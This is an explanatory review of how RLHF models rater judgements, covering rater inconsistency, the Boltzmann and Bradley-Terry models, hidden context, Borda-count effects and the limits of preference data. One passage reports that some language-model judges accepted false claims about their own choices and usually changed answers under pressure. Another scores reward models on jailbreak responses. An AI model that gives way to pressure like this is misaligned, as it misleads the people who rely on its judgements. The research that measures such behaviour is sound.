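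To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues needed people who had rated nearly the same thing twice, and they found two preference datasets that include such ratings, which most don't. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests are, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar prompts rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In an appendix, they use a far larger pool of PRISM pairs and find that 55% are inconsistent, close to the 56% they report for the typical PRISM rater.

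These figures overstate how unstable people are, because the paired prompts were similar but not identical. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same response, and only 44 of those came from the same model. In four of the seven pairs of requests from PluriHarms, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a 15-point gap between their ratings could be correct.

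In the 44 exact repeats, the two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and then 15 to a correct answer about burying a geocache. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. That reply could strike the same person as balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four more cases to inattention or confusion about the task, and judged only one to be a real but unsettled opinion. The classification is their own interpretation. They also selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how often people contradict themselves.

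The best evidence on whether raters are consistent comes from three pairs of PluriHarms requests that ask for the same thing in different words. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. At the extreme, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. So most raters were reasonably consistent, but a substantial minority were not. These are judgements of harm, on which people may well lack settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other.

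In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their preferences with an experiment borrowed from psychology. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, picked the better one and then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants missed the swap in 91% of cases, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

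This result is striking, but it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, and they had little reason to suspect that the page was giving them false information. Some of their explanations fitted the response they had really chosen, even though they reported nothing wrong. The experiment shows that raters don't remember or defend these preferences well, but only repeating the comparison can show whether they would make the same choice again.

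Using AI judges instead of people does not clearly solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their first preference had been weak. When Wu described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the median model changed it 91% of the time.

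### Are the errors random, and equally common for everyone?

The Boltzmann model assumes that a person's error yesterday doesn't affect whether they will err today. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) illustrate the problem in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* with a person who walks to work. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the model is told that the person wants a short walk, it still predicts route B on the fifth day. Most of us would predict route A, because people repeat even their bad habits.

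Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assumes that people choose a whole way of behaving and stick to it, so each observed action helps predict the next. They tested it on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. It predicted the players' moves far better than the Boltzmann model, which in some settings did no better than a random baseline. Playing a game is very different from comparing two emails, but raters have habits too, and one who skims will keep missing the same kind of mistake.

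Some habits are common to many people. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. If raters favoured one side of the screen as strongly, two identical emails would get the same 80–20 split as the friendly and formal ones. Showing the responses in random order turns this preference into noise, because each response benefits from it half the time.

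Showing answers in random order does not correct for a preference for long ones. Longer summaries accounted for part of the success of OpenAI's early summarising models. Wu trained a reward model on comparisons in which half the labels, chosen at random, had been reversed, leaving no information about what people preferred. Its scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels. A reward model's tendency to score long answers higher may therefore come partly from the network rather than the raters.

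Assuming that β is the same for everyone can also distort the inferred rewards. Suppose half the raters are careful, with β = 2, and half are in a hurry, with β = 0.5. On the two emails, whose rewards differ by 1.39, the careful raters choose the friendly version 94% of the time and the hurried ones 67%. Together they produce an 80–20 split, as they would if everyone had a β of 1. On a pair with twice the gap, the mixed group chooses the better response 90% of the time, whereas a uniform group would choose it 94% of the time. A developer who assumes a single β will therefore underestimate the larger gap. Models with a separate β for each rater exist, but they need enough judgements from each person to estimate it.

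Reliability seems to vary with the question as well as the person. PluriHarms includes two harmless requests about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and 5% of the people who rated both gave them scores more than 30 points apart. For the two reactor requests, 24% did. Some raters were also more consistent than others, but they fell along a smooth range with no distinct group of bad raters. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the difference, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

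Ghafouri and colleagues claim that rater errors in PluriHarms favour one side, which random errors should not do. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. Most people varied less within a theme than chance would produce. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score across individuals was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, and that treating everyone alike makes the combined verdict too lenient.

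The paper's abstract reports, based on this analysis, that filtering out the inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100 and reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. However, the 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, since that average lies midway between the two means. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a simulation for the majority verdicts that repeatedly draws five raters per request and uses a score of 50 as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts are evidently so close that almost any change in raters will reverse them.

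The permissive pattern also has another explanation. The measure compares a rater's scores for different requests on the same theme, so a rater who distinguishes a mild request about self-harm from a severe one will look less consistent than a rater who marks everything on the subject as dangerous. Strict raters may score as consistent because they make fewer distinctions. The data show that removing "unreliable" raters can change the average rating, so filtering is not a neutral clean-up, but they don't show that the stricter verdict is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

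### Do other options change the choice?

In the Boltzmann model, the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{\beta[r(A) - r(B)]}$, regardless of the other options. Suppose a developer adds a third email that differs from the friendly one by a single word and has the same reward. The model then predicts that each friendly email will get 44% of the choices and that the formal email's share will fall from 20% to 11%. Real people who want a formal email would presumably still choose it, so its share would stay at 20% and the two friendly versions would divide the rest.

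The model also requires a stricter form of transitivity than the usual rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The exact percentages must also be consistent. If 80% choose A over B and 80% choose B over C, the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so 94% must choose A over C.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological research in which irrelevant alternatives and the order of presentation changed people's choices. When raters compare only two responses, no third option can affect the choice, though the order still can. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine responses at once, so the other responses could affect how they compared any two. The developer then split each ranking into pairs as if the rater had considered each pair alone.

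A group's majority preferences can also violate transitivity even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose one rater ranks three emails A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit gives all three emails the same reward, as it would if the raters had no preference among them.

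### Do raters want the same thing?

Other measurements have found less agreement than the 73% among InstructGPT's raters. Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the company. Wu's own participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 73% agreement would mean majorities of about five to one, 63% about three to one, and 56% about two to one.

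None of these figures shows why raters disagree. If 100 raters each choose the friendly email four times out of five at random, any two of them will agree about 68% of the time. The same is true if 80 raters always choose it and 20 never do, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives the same reward in both cases. To tell the two groups apart, the developer has to ask each rater the same question twice. Raters in the first group would contradict themselves 32% of the time, while those in the second never would. Developers usually report how often raters agree with each other, but they need to know how often each rater repeats the same answer to tell error from difference of opinion.

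Much of the disagreement between raters probably reflects real differences in preference. Wu cites an analysis that found diverging preferences with systematic causes in more than 30% of examples. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, review earlier research on labelled data in general. One study found that people's beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic. Another found that language datasets and models match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people better than those of others.

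Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each rater could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. The developer should write a clearer question if raters have different definitions, but might train models that suit different people if they have different values.

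Whether a dissenting rater has made a mistake depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at, they may provide evidence about some fact, or their judgements may carry authority of their own. In the first role, a rater who departs from the designers' view has made a mistake. In the second, the same dissent is one more observation to weigh. In the third, it is closer to a vote, and it would be odd to call a losing vote an error. The Bradley-Terry model treats dissent the same way in all three roles.

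### What quantity are raters judging?

Even when raters have stable preferences and make few errors, training can infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong basis for their judgments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using tasks that unfold over many steps, such as steering a car. Raters compare two short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption, which dates from the 2017 work on simulated robots, is that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible decisions.

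When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given position. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal, and the goal is four steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. The first agent started at −4, lost 2 and can still finish with a further loss of 2, so its regret is 0. The second has also lost 2 but now needs six more steps, so its regret is 4. Putting regret into the logistic function predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first clip, which seems much closer to what people would do.

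The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Suppose a rater compares a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with a clip of a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The total reward model predicts a preference for the first clip, because only the scraped car has lost any reward so far, while the regret model predicts a preference for the second. The models also differ when an outcome depends on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high total reward, but the regret model still treats the purchase as a bad decision.

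Knox and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, preferences based on regret are enough to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, but preferences based on total reward sometimes are not. For example, a gamble might have an even chance of losing 10 points or winning some other amount, while a safe option is worth nothing. A rater who judges by total reward and never errs will rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worse than the safe option on average if the prize is 9 points, and better if it is 11, so the learner cannot work out which option is better from any number of such comparisons. If the rater made Boltzmann errors, the learner could use their frequency to infer the sizes of the gaps in reward.

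Rater errors do not reveal whether the learner has added a constant to the reward for every step, because comparisons of equally long clips give the same results either way. An agent that loses a point per step should hurry to the goal, but if the learner adds two points to each step, the agent gains a point per step and should never arrive. The constant can therefore reverse the aim of a task whose length can vary, though it is harmless when raters compare complete responses to a single prompt.

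To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid. The agent had to reach its destination while avoiding sheep, and could pick up coins on the way. Regret predicted the workers' preferences better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched human interests better. The study used only one simple game, whose rules the raters had learned. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in a field they don't know.

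Knox and colleagues show that the two preference models coincide when both clips start from the same position, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a later study, also notes that the usual way of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption. The two models differ again when a response is one step in a longer conversation. For example, when a user wants an email written, the assistant's best response may be to ask first, "Has the landlord ignored earlier messages?" A rater who rewards the question is judging what it will lead to, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner treats such a judgement as immediate reward.

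Knox and colleagues suspect that raters can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design can push them toward either. If so, a developer can sometimes fix a mismatch between how raters judge and what the formula assumes by changing the instructions instead of the formula.

### When do errors average out?

The usual defence of RLHF is that it does not need perfect raters, because individual errors cancel over many judgements. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing the friendly email, the share of 100 raters who choose it will typically differ from 80% by about four percentage points, and the share of 10,000 by less than half a point. The errors are even useful in the Boltzmann model, where how often people choose the worse option is used to estimate the size of the reward gap. In practice, many pairs get only one judgement, but a reward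 model can still average over the many pairs that share a feature.

PluriHarms contains an example where averaging works and one where it fails. The table shows how raters scored the three pairs of requests in the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent.

| Request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording |
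|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual raters were almost equally inconsistent about the app and the reactor. For the app, their scores changed in both directions, so the averages differ by only about one point. For the reactor, more of the changes were in the same direction, and the second wording scored 15 points lower. Asking more people would measure that 15-point difference more precisely but would not shrink it. One researcher decided that the two reactor requests were equivalent, and someone who thinks the first wording is more dangerous would not call the difference an error.

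Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if a fraction $f$ of judgements come from raters in an unusual state, such as exhaustion, that changes their chance of preferring one response by $\delta$, the overall share of judgements preferring that response moves by $f\delta$. If a fifth of judgements are affected and the change is 15 percentage points, the share moves by three points, whether there are a hundred raters or a million. This can happen without the raters influencing each other, as long as their errors are in the same direction.

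A different problem is that raters who work for the same contractor, with the same instructions and deadlines, may make similar errors, so each additional rater adds less information. If raters work in groups of $n$ and the correlation between raters within a group is $\rho$, the number of raters is effectively divided by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Adding raters to the same five groups could never raise that number above 50. If preferences are evenly split, the typical error in the estimated share rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7. Adding groups would reduce this error, provided the groups don't all err in the same direction.

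Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that these numbers are illustrations. Their paper, dated 30 September 2026, offers a hypothesis, five predictions, a method for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but it doesn't measure raters' states or how those states affect preferences. The hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, and that training passes this preference on to the model. The supporting evidence comes mostly from content moderators, whose work exposes them to violent and abusive material, often with low pay and little support. Direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses is limited, and nobody has measured how strongly their errors are correlated.

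The hypothesis would be less likely if raters' choices stayed stable over long shifts and after runs of distressing prompts, after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. Checking this would require records of who judged what and when. Public datasets often include timestamps, but they identify raters less reliably and rarely show what else a rater had seen that day.

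## What happens to the learned reward when the assumptions are false?

With better records of who judged what, developers could learn how raters choose, but they could not fully determine what raters want even if they recorded every choice anyone will ever make.

### What choices alone cannot settle

Of 100 raters, 80 chose the friendly email to the landlord. If β is 1, the friendly email's reward is 1.39 higher than the other email's. If β is −1, its reward is 1.39 lower, and raters tend to pick the worse option. Both explanations predict the same 80–20 split, so asking more raters would not show which is correct. Everyone rejects the second explanation, but the choices alone don't justify rejecting it.

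Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's reward. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner that turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill, habits and mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. The result holds even for an observer who can predict the person perfectly, so more observation can't help. If an AI system acts on the person's behalf, there is always some reward, compatible with everything the person has done, under which the system falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

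Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that idea on explanations of a person's behaviour, measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some absurd explanations are very short, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment and always succeed. A sensible explanation needs far more detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite, since reversing both the reward and the planner, which turns the reward into actions, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language,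 and the claim that sensible explanations are much longer is a conjecture that the paper supports with examples.

People nevertheless guess each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions, about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. RLHF also makes a normative assumption, that β is positive. This is easy to accept when a rater has just answered "Which of these is better?", because it only requires that people usually answer such questions truthfully.

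### Why measuring β takes a known reward

Even if β is known to be positive, its size can't be inferred from the choices alone, because they depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately by giving people a reward and asking them to choose according to it. Suppose raters are told that one option is worth one point more than another, and 88% pick it. The log odds are about 2, so β is about 2. If the same people are equally reliable when they judge emails, their 80–20 split means a reward gap of 0.69, instead of the 1.39 implied by assuming β is 1.

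That condition is doubtful, since counting points is a different task from judging the tone of an email. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this procedure for simplicity over practicality. A developer could instead estimate β and the reward together, but would then need assumptions about which rewards are plausible.

When one β applies to every choice, it only sets the units of reward, and a developer can cancel its effect on the policy by adjusting λ, the weight of the KL penalty. The value of β matters when a developer combines answers of different reliability, or when the possible rewards have a fixed range, as they did in experiments by Ghosal and colleagues. Simulated people gave five pieces of feedback on routes through a grid of coloured squares, and a program calculated how likely each of 1,000 possible rewards was. When the simulated people were very unreliable, using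 a fitted β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as using the true β.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the friendly email's true reward is 1.39 higher than the formal one's, and a rater picks the formal one by mistake. The true reward gives that choice a probability of 33% at an assumed β of 0.5, 20% at 1, and 1.5% at 3, so at 3 a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of such a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise guessing low because, if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any assumed β.

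The advice doesn't apply directly to a reward model whose rewards can be as large or small as the data require, because overestimating every rater's reliability equally only shrinks the gaps between rewards. It is still dangerous, though, to trust a hurried rater as much as a careful one.

### How wrong does the reward become?

β describes how often people err, but many errors have a direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over random events. They used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check an inference against it. Each simulated person acted in small random environments, and a program inferred which of 64 possible rewards the person had.

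When the program correctly modelled a person's irrationality, seven of the eight kinds could make its inference more accurate than it was for a perfectly rational person, at some strength and with enough data. For example, a rational driver may merge and stay in lane whether or not they like speed, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake only if they like speed, so their behaviour reveals the preference.

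When the program treated a systematically irrational person as merely noisy, however, its inference could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength was still better than assuming noise.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a nearly perfect model of a person can, in the worst case, still lead to a badly wrong reward, though its results for typical cases are more hopeful. The paper studies demonstrations, in which people show a task instead of comparing two attempts at it. In the worst case, the model can be arbitrarily close to the truth in every situation but wrong at exactly the recorded actions. For example, a driver can turn the wheel by any angle, so a model can be nearly perfect over all angles and yet wrong about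 the few in the data. Real biases have no reason to line up with a dataset in this way.

The hopeful result needs a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make a person less inclined to choose it, so someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch because chocolate has improved. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{\text{inferred}} - \theta_{\text{true}}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true behaviour} \,\|\, \text{assumed behaviour}\big)$$

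where the constant $c$ is larger when the probability of an action responds more sharply to changes in θ. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated biases in grid tasks and a moon-landing game, and with demonstrations from real people. Simple navigation problems that break the condition do exist, though, and the proof assumes that perfect knowledge of the person would identify the reward, which is the very thing Armstrong and Mindermann put in doubt.

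The two studies are compatible, because Chan and colleagues examined strong biases and Hong and colleagues small ones. In comparisons, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. If raters accidentally press the wrong button 1% of the time, a true majority of 80% becomes 79.4%, and the inferred reward gap drops only from 1.39 to 1.35. A majority of 99.9% becomes 98.9%, and the gap drops from 6.9 to 4.5, which is a large error but leaves the better response ahead. A preference for longer responses can reverse the ranking. If it adds 0.5 to the apparent reward of the longer response, a shorter response that is better by 0.3 loses.

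People may also still be finding out what they like. Someone new to a film service might try comedies and westerns before settling on thrillers, and a program that treated every early choice as a preference would be misled. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can learn about such a person's preferences. An observer who knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best by copying the latest choice, but can't learn how much better it is than the others. If the person instead settles into Boltzmann choices, still picking comedies now and then, the observer can eventually learn the sizes of those gaps from how often the person picks each option.

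### Lowering β where a bias is likely

If some judgements deserve less trust than others, an obvious repair is to give each its own β. Earlier methods estimate β for each rater, or lower it on questions that seem difficult. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that a difficult question is no reason to discard a good answer to it, so they set β for each individual choice. An AI judge estimates the probability $D$ that the response the rater chose reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula is

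$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

Here θ is the threshold at which a choice starts to lose weight, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight falls. With a threshold of 0.5 and $k$ = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. Since β also scales how much each choice changes the reward at the start of training, three suspect choices would have a combined influence of 0.15, compared with 0.95 for one trusted choice.

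The test data came from questions designed to trigger known biases. One asks whether Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second answer, which can't be more probable than the first. Horter and colleagues built preference data in which the biased answer won three times out of four, then trained a reward model and a language model on it. On the larger of two datasets, the language model gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time with a fixed β and 67.6% with the adjusted β, compared with 42.4% before this training. When the biased answer won five times out of six, the adjusted β still gave 53.5%. The smaller dataset had only 21 test questions, so its gain over the original model could have been due to chance.

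These effects are large, but no person supplied the biased choices, and every question had a correct answer. Much of the improvement also depended on the AI judge. After a correction based on 20 labelled examples for each bias, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. The method improved accuracy over a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge detected most reliably, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. A model trained on the judge's verdicts alone might have done about as well.

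Nobody can mark a choice between two email tones as correct in the same way. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend it only where long-running psychological research has established the error. The assumption about what counts as a mistake then comes from that research and from the AI judge.

### Hidden context

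Feedback sometimes conflicts even though no one has made a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, their mood, or the instructions they were following.

Their example is an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback removes information that poorer students need. Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B includes it.

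| | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who don't need the grant | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Students who need it | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins by 60 to 40, although B is worth far more on average. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. If the base policy writes each answer half the time, a policy trained at λ = 0.1 would write A 98% of the time.

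More data would not fix this, because different values can produce the same choices. Suppose instead that the 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, while the 40% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1. The choices would again favour A by 60 to 40, but A would now be worth 0.96 on average and B only 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context. Averaging also assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, which is open to objection. A developer who rejects averaging must still accept some way of settling the disagreement, and the training procedure already includes one.

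That way is a voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average share of wins against all the others. The link comes from the loss used to fit the reward model. When the loss is as low as it can go, the predicted wins for each response $a$ add up to the same total as its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b) = \sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The right-hand side grows with $r(a)$, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by wins if the data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score.

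With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote. Adding more responses can change which of the two ranks higher. For example, a third answer, C, might mention the grant but explain it badly. The well-off 60% prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
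| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward for B is now 0.31 higher than the reward for A, although the same 60% still prefer A to B. Including C reversed the order, even though nobody ranks it first. Here the reversal helps the students who need the grant, but a different third answer could have hurt them. Which answers get compared depends on what the model happened to write when the developer was collecting data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, describes a known failing of the Borda count, in which an option that beats every other head to head, as A does here, can still lose.

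Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes losses that imitate other voting rules, but tests them only on synthetic data. Every voting rule has some such defect, so anyone choosing another loss must decide which defect to accept.

Hidden context is often harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned order matches the order of average values. The two orders can differ when the context matters much more for some responses than for others, as with the grant.

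### Reward models that predict a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible values for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts an average and a spread. The other, which they call categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something missing from the data may be affecting people's judgements.

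They tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A reward model trained on the combined data has no input indicating which question a rater was answering. They then used the reward models to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

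| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

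The cautious versions use the first percentile of a response's predicted values as its score, so a response that is very helpful but also very harmful gets a low score. This caution accounts for the improvement, since without it both new models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The best version preferred the harmful response about half as often as the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. These figures describe reward models choosing between ready-made responses, and a chatbot trained on their scores might behave differently.

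The predicted ranges revealed the hidden context. In the average-and-spread model, the text of the response could explain 89% of the variation on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

A predicted range still comes from comparisons, so it can't recover what they leave out. In the grant example, a cautious score ought to favour B, whose value is never below 0.9. The alternative values produce the same choices, but under them B is worth nothing to 60% of people, so a cautious score ought to favour A. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases without a further assumption about how values vary between people.

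### What perfect comparisons leave out

The same problem can arise with a single rater who has settled opinions and makes no errors. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a trained language model as a collection of strategies plus a rule for choosing which strategy to use on each prompt. The rule can't distinguish between some prompts, so the model has to handle those prompts in the same way. Choosing how to handle them works like a vote in which each prompt is a voter.

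Suppose three maths problems look alike. Strategy A answers directly, which works on the first two but fails on the third. Strategy B is a trick that works only on the third. Strategy C checks every step, so it solves all three but is tedious to read.

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

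A beats each of the others on two of the three problems, so it has the highest Borda count and training selects it. C has the highest total value but is not the best answer to any problem. If the rater had given scores, training would have selected C.

The general theorem covers every method of learning from comparisons, even if the developer can request unlimited, error-free comparisons at any time. For any starting model, there is some set of values for which the trained model falls short of the best one available by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often real tasks come close to it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning is one such task, because backtracking (going back over earlier steps to correct them) is often unnecessary but occasionally essential. For each of 50 questions,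 they compared two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Their annotator chose the answer without it in a substantial majority of cases, but the annotator was another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the result is only indirect evidence about human raters.

Rater error can help here, because its frequency indicates how strong a preference is. In the grant example, suppose people follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The well-off students barely care, so only 52% of them choose A, while 73% of the students who need the grant choose B. Overall, A gets 42% of the choices. The inferred gap is 0.31 in favour of B, close to the true average difference of 0.34. As β rises, people with weak preferences make fewer mistakes, and above a β of about 16 the majority chooses A, so in this case more reliable raters would produce a worse reward.

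A developer who relies on this assumes that errors become rarer as preferences get stronger, in exactly the way the formula requires. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can check this from the comparisons alone, and that assuming other plausible patterns of error doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is its value divided by the total value of the pair. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 then produce the same choices as 0.09 and 0.01, so the comparisons can't distinguish a prompt where the choice matters a great deal from one where it hardly matters. Zhao and colleagues prove that the shortfall can still be severe under this pattern.

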